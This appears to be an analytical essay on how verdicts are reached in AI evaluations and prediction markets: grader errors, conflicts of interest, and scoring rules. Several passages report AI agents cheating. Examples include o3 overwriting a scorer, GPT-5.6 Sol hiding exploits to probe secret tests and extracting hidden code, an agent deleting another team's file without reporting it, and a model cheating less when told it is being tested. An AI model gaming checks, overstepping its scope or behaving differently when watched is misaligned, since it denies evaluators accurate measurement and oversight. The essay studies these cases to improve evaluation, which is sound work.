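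Many disagreements between model graders and people concern borderline cases. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models matched that of three human annotators on 92.2% of 500 responses. The researchers attributed 24 of 39 disagreements about harm to borderline severity, ten to cultural context and five to plain mistakes by the models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses six criteria instead of one "safe or unsafe" label, and finds that graders' disagreements vary with the criterion and the kind of harm.

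Automatic graders can also disagree with people on clear cases. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses and could mark them as ambiguous or partly harmful. The sample included many responses on which automatic graders had disagreed, so a high share of hard cases was to be expected, and 108 were still ambiguous after the two people resolved their differences. GPT-4o matched their labels on only 103 of the 132 clear responses.

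Someone who has to approve a model for release has reason to prefer false alarms to missed harmful responses, since the public may see what the grader misses. But false alarms hurt legitimate users. If a grader flags responses for their topic rather than their content, and developers train a model to avoid those flags, the model may learn to refuse a nurse's question about overdoses.

### Reading transcripts for cheating

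To decide whether an agent cheated, a grader reads the transcript, which records the agent's actions, their results and sometimes its written reasoning. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking a shortcut that falls outside the task's scope or breaks the rules. The tasks are hacking exercises in which the agent may break into the target machine but may not attack the system that runs the evaluation.

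AISI uses the label "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, which is sensible because intent is very hard to establish. When researchers asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

Even without the question of intent, a grader has to distinguish cheating from failure. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which an agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can cheat to raise this score by removing difficult orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence. An honest agent that gets some quantities wrong can end up with the same inflated score. Kezendirane distinguished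 the two by replaying every action and checking whether undoing the suspicious ones lowered the score.

Fourteen of 58 runs (24%) contained one of the two kinds of cheating. With one set of instructions, a grader based on Llama 3.1 8B caught 13 of them but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. All its flags together would have put the cheating rate at 64%. With different instructions, it flagged no honest runs but caught only four cheats, which would have put the rate at 7%. Changing the instructions mainly changed which error the grader made. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught nine cheats with one false alarm. A simple program that looked for the two forbidden actions caught all 14, also with one false alarm.

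The program could only detect kinds of cheating that somebody had thought of, so Kezendirane scripted a new one. The agent added irrelevant orders to its list and completed them, which reduced the share of orders left unfinished. Gemini usually described this accurately but never called it manipulation in the first five runs or the 25 that followed, even when its instructions defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. With the full log, Llama flagged all 25 of the later runs and none of 25 honest ones. But its explanations described things that hadn't happened, such as the removal of required orders, and checking only the verdicts would have missed these errors.

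A stricter test requires the grader to identify the offence. In HackBench, a benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), the grader has to list the commands that made up the cheating, and researchers compare its list with audited labels. Llama would probably have earned less credit there for the catches it made by luck.

Sometimes the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence to judge whether a run involved cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model the task description, the transcript and the result, but no records from the host computer. By majority vote over three attempts, the model missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, which is worse than chance. Kezendirane reports that *BenchShield*'s detector, which uses the host records, is 96% accurate.

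Another check is to rerun the agent's work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recomputed each submission's score on hidden data without using a language model. This audit works best when cheating has inflated the score a lot. The hidden score typically differed from the reported one by 0.08 in the cheating submissions it flagged and by 0.01 in those it missed. Three model reviewers also read the submissions. They agreed well on whether to flag one, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.76 in two settings, but kappa fell to between 0.60 and 0.63 when they had to choose among "honest", "uncertain", "attempted" and "hack".

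### What the audits count

Published cheating rates for cybersecurity tests vary widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives three: 0.3% of logs in an audit by the US standards institute NIST, 3.4% of successful runs in another study, and 37.1% of passes in Kouremetis's own audit of 22 models on 23 tasks.

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. Models in Kouremetis's audit passed 41.5% of runs, and passed 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up 15.4% of all runs. That figure is better to compare with NIST's 0.3%, but it is still about 50 times higher. Differences in models, tasks and definitions could all contribute.

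Kouremetis counts searching the web for a published solution as cheating. The agents were not explicitly told to avoid this until the later conditions of the experiment, so one could argue that some of them had merely used an available tool. Whether the searches were cheating matters a great deal for a claim about misbehaviour but hardly matters for a test of hacking skill, because an agent that looks up the answer hasn't shown the skill either way. METR faces a related choice about how to count cheating runs when it estimates time horizons.

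Auditors focus mostly on avoiding false accusations. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, and warns that its tool may have missed others. AISI revised its model grader several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found to estimate how much it missed. It presents the resulting rates as lower bounds. For its published capability results, it also has people review transcripts.

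This preference is reasonable, because honest failures are usually far more common than cheating and somebody has to read every flag. But a low rate may reflect a cautious grader as much as an honest model. Human review can also go wrong, since a hurried reviewer can overturn correct verdicts. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (11 November 2026), peralice described skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating and suspecting a bug in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 had claimed to use slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the difference was material.

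### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

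In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't submit a report. Most people would call this bad behaviour, but whether it is cheating or carelessness depends on what the agent knew about the file. AISI's definition would also require the deletion to be out of scope or against the rules.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. A few wrong verdicts can't explain a gap that large, but they matter much more for the lowest scores. Each scenario contributes up to four percentage points to the average, so a single cheating verdict in one scenario's five runs would be enough to produce Astra's 0.8%. If that verdict were a false alarm, the true rate would be zero. If it were correct but the grader had missed another case,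 the true rate would be 1.6%, double the reported one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the difference between it and Astra is uncertain even if every verdict is right.

On the tracker's front page, Gray Swan explains how it calculates the score but not how it checks individual verdicts. It also keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this makes it hard for outsiders to decide whether the agent with the deleted file deserved its label.

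Other tests give quite different numbers for the same models. Gray Swan puts both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. On an unfinished benchmark that peralice describes, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. That benchmark's scenarios may simply have been more tempting. In one of them, Fable's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Even if every verdict were correct, then, the results might not show how Fable behaves outside tests.

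### Deciding that a model is dangerous

Developers also decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards under their own policies. The developer usually writes the criteria, gathers the evidence and gives the verdict.

OpenAI's 2023 framework, as quoted by Epoch AI, rated a model "high" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it let an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that let someone with basic training create a known one. The definition doesn't specify what the assistance must improve on, which could be a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. Either condition was sufficient, so a model could be rated "high" without helping anyone develop a new threat. Many forecasters in the survey discussed earlier argued that models would struggle to produce truly novel threats, which may well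 have been right but is relevant only to the first condition.

Anthropic had a similar threshold in 2025, which a model met if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. The word "significantly" leaves about as much discretion as "meaningfully".

Nobody can test either condition directly, because that would mean having novices build weapons. Developers instead use substitutes, such as knowledge tests and trials of harmless laboratory steps, and judge how far the results carry over. The capability level tested also varies by area. The headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list evaluations for both "High" and "Critical" capabilities in biology, only for "Critical" in cybersecurity, and only for "High" in AI self-improvement. A verdict of "not reached" could therefore refer to different degrees of danger in different areas.

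In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, saying it had not established that the model had passed the threshold but could no longer rule it out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. Both companies made the final decision internally. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer decided for Anthropic, and OpenAI's leadership decided on the advice of an internal safety group.

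Outside review has so far provided a limited check on these verdicts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report on behalf of METR. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Reviewers with only that report can test the company's reasoning but have to take the underlying verdicts largely on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

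A developer judging whether its own model is dangerous can have reasons to prefer either error. A "yes" brings expensive safeguards and unwelcome attention, and some forecasters expected OpenAI to understate its risks for that reason. Epoch AI thinks they may have overestimated this incentive, since OpenAI's risk ratings did rise. But a wrong "no" could contribute to a catastrophe, while a wrong "yes" mostly costs money and blocks some researchers' legitimate questions.

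### Caution and measurement

The argument for erring towards caution depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. Suppose adding unnecessary safeguards does one unit of harm, and releasing a dangerous model without them does 50. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%. Waiting for proof of danger would be reckless, especially as that proof might come from an attack.

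The reply is that such a verdict no longer measures the model. "High" might mean that the model is almost certainly dangerous or that there is a 3% chance of it, and readers can't tell which. The verdict also depends on costs. If the same safeguards became ten times cheaper, the developer should act when the chance of danger is about 0.2%, so it might declare more models dangerous although the models hadn't changed. Someone counting those declarations would wrongly conclude that capability had jumped. Later evidence can also hardly show that "we can't rule it out" was wrong, so nobody learns whether the developer's judgment was good.

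This problem also affects forecasters. The survey's median forecast gave a 30% chance that OpenAI's rating for these weapons would rise from medium to high. To forecast a precautionary rating well, people have to predict the company's caution as well as the model's ability.

Each argument is right about a different use of the verdict. A company can apply safeguards even if it thinks the model probably doesn't meet the danger threshold, and also publish its estimate of the chance that it does, such as 10%. Researchers could then compare these estimates over time and check them against later evidence. A developer can likewise block every reply that an oversensitive grader flags, while using human labels to estimate how many were really harmful. Estimates for danger thresholds would be much rougher than for harmful replies, because there are few past cases to calibrate them against. A company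 may also not want to say publicly that there is a 10% chance its product could help someone build a weapon.

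## Conflicts of interest among those who judge

A developer that rates the danger of its own model has a conflict of interest because it stands to gain or lose from the verdict. The stake is often money, but it can also be reputation or future work. A judge with a conflict of interest is biased only if the stake changes the verdicts. For example, a referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if every call is correct.

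An interested party can also shift a result without knowingly giving a wrong verdict, in at least four ways:

- **Choosing the judge.** OpenAI, for example, picked the medalists who marked its olympiad proofs.
- **Choosing which close cases get a second look.** A developer may recheck its model's failures but not its passes.
- **Choosing what to publish.** A company can keep quiet about a bad result.
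- **Altering the source.** Someone can change the web page or price that a resolver relies on.

Selective rechecking can distort a score even if every correction is right. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly fails six of those and wrongly passes four of the other 40, so the score is 58. If the developer rechecks only the failures and finds all six mistakes, the score rises to 64. Rechecking all 100 results would have given the correct score of 60.

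Selective publication works in a similar way. Suppose a company tests a model in five equally good set-ups, and luck moves each score by about 2 points (one standard deviation). The highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average, even if the grader made no mistakes.

### The vote on the Ukraine mineral deal

Alexander's *Mantic Monday* describes a dispute over a Polymarket question from early 2025, which asked whether Ukraine would agree before April to a deal giving the United States access to its minerals. Holders of the UMA token, who vote on disputed Polymarket questions, had to decide the answer. In February the two countries seemed to have agreed, but the voters ruled that this was not a full agreement, and the deal then collapsed. In March a group of traders holding "Yes" tried again. They waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people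 were voting, then flooded the discussion with arguments that the February agreement had counted after all.

Two minutes before voting closed, a Polymarket employee announced that the company thought the answer should be "No". UMA voters almost always follow such statements, but this time they had no time to switch. Polymarket then changed its position to "Yes", and 99% of the vote went that way. The price of "Yes" had risen from 9% to 100% over 24 and 25 March, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). About $7 million had been traded in the market.

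UMA's supporters denied that this was an attack on the voting system. But *The Oracle Is Not Enough* treats the verdict as wrong, because public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed yet.

A trader who bought "Yes" shares at 9 cents and gave the campaign only a one-in-five chance of working could expect to more than double their money. Voters with no bet also had a financial stake, because UMA takes tokens from those who end up in the minority. DL News viewed a conversation in which a token holder admitted voting against their own opinion of how a market should resolve.

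Polymarket may have had a stake too. Alexander says it changed its position to protect its record of always having its guidance followed. That is a guess about motive, but it fits the order of events, since nothing about the deal had changed in between.

The mineral vote shows that voters who fear a penalty can be nearly unanimous about a wrong answer, so even a 99% majority is not reliable evidence that a case was easy. Large majorities are common in UMA votes. DL News found that in 26 of 30 recent disputes, at least 95% of the vote went to the winning side, though many of those answers may have been obvious.

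A few large holders can start such a rush. According to *SoK* (2025), a study of blockchain prediction markets, the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of votes. The top 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a verdict alone. Other voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once they see large holders backing something else.

UMA's penalties are also small compared with some of the bets. All UMA tokens together were worth roughly $46 million in May 2026, and a market disputed a month later, on permanent peace with Iran, had $345 million in bets. That comparison exaggerates how easy an attack would be, because trading volume can count the same dollar many times and anyone who tried to buy enough tokens would drive up their price. Still, *The Oracle Is Not Enough* identifies a real gap in the design, which doesn't tie what dishonest voters lose to what they could win on a particular market.

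### Voters with bets on the outcome

UMA votes and Polymarket bets are recorded on public blockchains, so journalists could check how often voters judge their own bets. Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, reports that Barron's randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA voters had resolved over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet, and all of these voters voted in line with their bets.

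The Wall Street Journal found that a voter had a direct stake in only about one in five disputes, although at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). That rate is much lower than Barron's 72%, and sampling error can't explain the difference, because the 95% interval for Barron's figure is roughly 58% to 83%. The two newspapers may have counted different kinds of dispute or matched wallets to accounts differently. Both could also have missed bets that voters placed through wallets nobody had linked to them.

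The perfect match between bets and votes is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because someone who reads the rules and concludes that the answer is "Yes" will naturally both buy and vote "Yes". The money would be the likely cause if voters who had bought early stuck with their bets after the evidence turned against them, while voters without bets in the same disputes changed sides. Devor doesn't report such a comparison.

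UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the votes in question "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Even if that is true, the voters could still have been biased. His reply also doesn't address whether they influenced other voters, which a voter can do by announcing a vote before the count.

Polymarket traders bet on whether Donald Trump would talk to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. On 29 March the price of "Yes" reached 96.5% without any news, apparently because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a "Yes" vote on Discord. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved "No". Two voters had bets on "No", and both voted "No". They had a clear conflict of interest, but their verdict was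 defensible, and Polymarket's statement seems to have affected the outcome far more than their votes did.

Some voters defend voting on markets in which they hold positions. One known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to doing so regularly and told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". Traders often know the rules and the evidence best, but a trader can understand a type of market without having money on the one in dispute. If the Journal's figures are right, most disputes already go to a vote in which no voter has a known stake.

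Polymarket says that 0.21% of its markets needed a vote over the previous year, which is lower than the figures quoted earlier. But the number of votes is growing with the platform. UMA held 354 Polymarket votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier.

### The altered war map

Someone who wants a particular verdict may be able to get it by changing the source the resolver relies on, without influencing the resolver. In November 2025 Polymarket offered a bet on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine, by the middle of the month. The platform relied on an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and that the advance disappeared from the map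 after the bet resolved.

ISW (2025) said that someone had made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15–16 November, and that it was gone before normal work began on the 16th. Its statement doesn't mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some traders stood to make as much as 33,000%, which implies they had paid about 0.3 cents for a share worth a dollar. Users had put $1.3 million into the market.

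On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him. It is unknown whether he had any interest in the bets, according to Ukranews' *ISW analyst changed the battle map which affected bets on Myrnohrad*. The map was certainly wrong, but nobody has publicly proved a conflict of interest, although the timing makes one easy to suspect. This differs from the Trump–Xi vote, where there was certainly a conflict of interest but not certainly an error.

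The criteria made the market easy to exploit. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, a sister market, counted a key intersection as captured if any part of it was shaded red on the map by the deadline, regardless of any later loss of control. If the earlier market had the same rules, a few hours of red shading were enough to satisfy them.

ISW has since added notes showing whether the day's map is final or still being edited. These will protect traders only if a market's resolution criteria require the final version. ISW also strongly objected to the use of its maps to settle bets. It had become a resolver without agreeing to, like the mathematicians whose opinions could have settled the olympiad bets.

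Automated sources can be manipulated too. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University on about 16,000 five-minute contracts, which Polymarket settles at the price of bitcoin when they expire. The researchers found repeated bursts of bitcoin buying or selling in the last few seconds. They estimate that this trading shifted roughly $1.28 million from ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months, or about $80 per contract.

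The verdicts in those contracts were arguably correct, because the traders really had moved the price, which was the event being judged. With a question about the top score on an AI leaderboard, both the event and the record of it can be manipulated. Somebody with access could edit the page, and a developer with a bet could pay for one more run before the deadline.

### Kurzweil's marks for his own predictions

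In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which included predictions for 2009. He later graded those predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied the record of AI forecasts, asked volunteers from the forum LessWrong and a Reddit page about the future to grade them too, and the results he reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* were very different from Kurzweil's.

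| | Kurzweil | Armstrong's volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | The author of the predictions | Nine people, out of 18 who had signed up |
| Items graded | 147 predictions | 172 separate statements |
| Near misses | "Essentially correct" if only a few years late | Graders chose from a five-step scale from true to false |
| Fully right | 78% | About 30% |
| Wrong | 2% | About a third |

The volunteers' percentages are approximate and come from readers' discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*. If the milder ratings are included, the results split about evenly between right and wrong, according to Armstrong's follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020).

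Kurzweil's allowance for near misses explains little of the gap. It raised his own score from 78% to 86%, and the table already excludes it. Armstrong's finer division of the text can't explain much either. Even if all 25 extra statements were wrong, Kurzweil's 115 correct predictions would still be 67% of the 172 statements.

Most of the gap probably comes from how each side interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small iPods as pins, and he argued that "personal computer" shouldn't be limited to products sold under that name. That reading is possible, but few people would have expected it in 1999. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes a similar complaint about his prediction that computers would disappear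 by 2010, which he defended as technically correct.

The volunteers could also make mistakes. Kurzweil had predicted displays that project images onto the eye, and could point to products by NEC and Brother. A volunteer who didn't know about these products might have marked the prediction false. Kurzweil also complained, with some reason, that critics picked out his few failures. Armstrong avoided that problem by including every statement and giving each volunteer the list in a different random order, so that volunteers who stopped early did not all skip the same statements.

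Splitting Kurzweil's text into separate statements could help him. One volunteer marked as false the claim that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, but had to give credit for the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

Kurzweil had a stake in his reputation as a forecaster, and he graded his own predictions far more generously than the volunteers did. But he also knew what he had meant, and probably knew more about the technology. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested showing the volunteers his arguments and seeing how many changed their minds. If most did, their ignorance of the products would be a good explanation for the gap. Somebody could test for self-interest by asking Kurzweil to grade a rival futurist's predictions from the same period. If he were equally generous, his standards would be loose but not self-serving.

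Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 34 volunteers and 105 statements. This time the volunteers rated more than half of the statements as strongly wrong. Luu notes in *Futurist predictions* that people still often repeat Kurzweil's claim of 86% accuracy, which is the score he gave his own predictions for 2009.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to flatter a model, but usually needs the developer's help. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR says it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the report.

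In return, OpenAI gave METR valuable information about how it had trained the model. An evaluator with only the public product could publish without asking anyone, but would have little of this information. OpenAI told METR, for instance, that it had not suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI also said it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

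These assurances supported METR's conclusion that the model was low-risk, but METR states that it assumed they were true without verifying them. METR also forecast that, on current trends, the time horizon of OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months. OpenAI shared confidential information about the assumptions behind that forecast, which readers can't check. If OpenAI had been mistaken or misleading, METR could have reached the wrong conclusion without making any error of its own.

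OpenAI had the right to approve the report, but this doesn't show that the company changed anything, and Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's later review. The pressure could also be indirect, because an evaluator that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to soften its language without being asked. Readers would find this hard to detect from the published text. METR disclosed the arrangement, so readers can at least take it into account.

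The same report contains an example of selective rechecking. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. To check that this wasn't far too low, it reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven problematic tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this "a highly biased procedure" because it had examined only failures, and it kept the lower figure as its main result.

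A one-sided check made sense here because METR was worried about underestimating a dangerous capability. The same check would be misleading in an advertisement. METR's check barely affected the comparison between models, since removing the seven tasks also raised the figure for GPT-5 by about 28%. A developer that rechecked only its own model's failures, and not a competitor's, would have gained a lead of about that size.

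### Whether a stake leads to wrong verdicts

The mineral vote is strong evidence that a stake in the outcome can lead judges to err, since traders campaigned for a verdict that would pay them and got it, even though it contradicted the facts. But other judges with a stake have done well. OpenAI's hand-picked olympiad graders probably reached the right score, and the Nemotron team's own estimate was only about two points above the official one. OpenAI also published GDPval even though a competitor's model came first.

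These examples don't show that self-grading is generally safe. OpenAI knew that mathematicians would read its proofs, and the Nemotron team knew that official graders would mark the same answers. People probably grade themselves more carefully when others can check. A developer that publishes only a percentage score runs much less risk of embarrassment.

When an outsider measures a lower score than the developer reported, the two have often tested different things, though readers may suspect that the developer accepted wrong answers. The forecasting survey's resolvers questioned OpenAI's scores for o3 because of the number of attempts and the possible cost. They didn't claim that the graders had accepted wrong solutions.

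Test settings can change results a great deal even when one organisation does all the testing. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, the time horizon fell from 2 hours 42 minutes to less than an hour, although METR could not use exactly the same set of tasks. METR also counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, and counting them as successes would have raised the 2 hour 42 minute estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes. If OpenAI had published the higher figure and METR the lower one, the 68-minute gap could have looked like a biased developer exaggerating its results, even though only the treatment of cheating differed.

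To separate the settings from the verdicts, the outsider can regrade the developer's own outputs. Let $S_{xy}$ be the score when $x$ runs the model and $y$ grades the outputs, with $d$ for the developer and $o$ for the outsider. Then

$$S_{dd} - S_{oo} = (S_{dd} - S_{do}) + (S_{do} - S_{oo})$$

The gap between a developer's score and an outsider's can be split into the difference between two graders on the same outputs and the difference between two sets of outputs under the same grader. Suppose the developer reports 72% and the outsider measures 60%. If the outsider gives the developer's outputs 69%, then grading accounts for 3 points of the gap, and differences between the runs account for 9.

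Even the 3 points might not come from self-interest, because the developer's grader may be more lenient with everyone. To test this, both graders should also mark a competitor's outputs without knowing whose they are. If the developer's grader is 3 points more generous there too, the cause is leniency. If the difference appears only for the developer's own model, self-interest becomes a much better explanation, although a style or mistake shared by the grader and the model could have the same effect.

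The 9 points could also reflect the developer's interest if the developer chose the settings to favor its model. Repeating the run with the same settings would show whether the score was lucky, but not whether the developer had tried ten other set-ups without reporting them. The outsider would need a record of every run, including unpublished ones, to find that out.

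## Criteria changed or reread after the result

Two graders who mark the same outputs can also end up with different scores because one of them changed the criteria after seeing the results. Post-hoc reinterpretation means changing or rereading the criteria once people know the result. It has a bad reputation, but resolvers and graders sometimes have good reasons to revisit their criteria. Four acts can look much the same from outside:

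- Clarifying a case that nobody foresaw. The criteria don't cover the case, so someone has to decide how they apply.
- Correcting an error. The criteria were fine, but someone misapplied them or got the arithmetic wrong.
- Changing a rule. The owner of the criteria openly replaces them with different ones.
- Rereading a rule to suit the result. The wording stays the same, but a judge who dislikes the outcome finds a new meaning in it.

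A judge who rereads a rule will normally call it a clarification, and may believe it.

### The reversal test

One way to tell these acts apart is to ask whether the same people would have made the same change after the opposite result. Suppose a developer's model does badly on a benchmark, and the developer then notices that ten tasks had unreasonably short time limits and drops them. This is ordinary maintenance if the developer would also have dropped them after a good result. Otherwise, the new score is biased, even though the time limits were too short.

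Nobody can observe whether someone would have changed the criteria if the result had been different, but there is usually some evidence. A rule written down before the result can't have been chosen to suit it. A later change is less likely to have been made to suit the result if it applies equally to competitors and to older results, or if it hurts the person making it.

The test detects selective motives but can't show whether a rule is good. A resolver could apply a silly definition consistently, and a correction made for selfish reasons can still be right.

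### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR runs each agent several times on about 230 software tasks and fits a curve to the passes and failures. If $h$ is the agent's time horizon and $t$ is the time a human expert needs for a task, the agent's chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

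When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is one half. The slope, $\beta$, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The formula requires a pass or a fail for every run, so METR had to decide how to score runs in which an agent cheats. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes OpenAI's o3 replacing a task's scoring function with one that always returned a perfect score. METR already gave no credit for successful cheating in its published results. By November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was counting cheating runs as failures.

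At first this rarely mattered. METR found cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, the largest group of tasks, although it was far more common on the research tasks in RE-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had run with its standard agent software. It hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In its report on the model, METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

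| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The case for the standard rule follows from METR's definition of cheating, which is exploiting a bug or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. An agent that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work. It might still be able to, so 11.3 hours may be too low if Sol could have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

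Dropping the runs probably favours the agent. Agents have the most to gain from cheating on tasks they can't solve, so many of the dropped runs would otherwise have been failures. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

If the cheats count as successes, the score measures how often the agent can get the scoring program to accept its work. That might interest someone who studies hacking, but it is weak evidence of how much software engineering the agent can do.

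The way cheating runs are scored can change an agent's time horizon about fourfold. Suppose an agent attempts only 16-hour tasks, solving 40% of them honestly, cheating on 20% and failing the other 40%. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. With $\beta$ at 0.6, roughly the slope that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, the corresponding time horizons would be about 8, 16 and 31 hours.

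METR didn't consider any of Sol's three figures a robust measurement. They depend heavily on which runs METR detected as cheating and how it treated those runs, and the two higher figures are far outside the range that the tasks cover. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or more. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the 270-hour figure is at least nine times the length of the longest task.

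METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. This is a reasonable way to reach a decision. But a real jump in ability might at first look just like Sol's results, and if evaluators use the trend to decide whether to believe a surprising measurement, that measurement can no longer test the trend.

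The standard rule passes the reversal test. METR had adopted it before Sol existed, applied it to other models, and published the alternatives alongside it. OpenAI had the right to review the report, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Deciding which runs count as cheating still requires judgment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that language models, keyword searches and people all flag suspicious runs, and that several human reviewers check them before changing any scores. Some cases are hard even for careful reviewers. In one programming task from 2025, agents often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored on the machine and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking, the usual term for such cheating, but admitted that looking for answers that don't exist might not be cheating.

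### What the scoring rule does to a trend

To estimate how fast time horizons are growing, take two models released $\Delta$ months apart, with time horizons $h_1$ and $h_2$. The doubling time is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\log_2(h_2/h_1)}$$

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol came out about seven months apart, and both give figures under two of the rules:

| Detected cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol | Doubling time |
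|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 2 h 42 min | 11.3 h | About 3.5 months |
| Counts as success | 3 h 50 min | Over 270 h | Under 1.2 months |

The table shows how a scoring rule can affect the growth rate, although two models are too few to establish a trend and METR revised its tasks and its calculation between the two. Counting cheats as successes multiplied the older model's time horizon by 1.4 and the newer one's by at least 24. If it had multiplied both by the same number, that number would have cancelled in $h_2/h_1$ and the doubling time wouldn't have changed.

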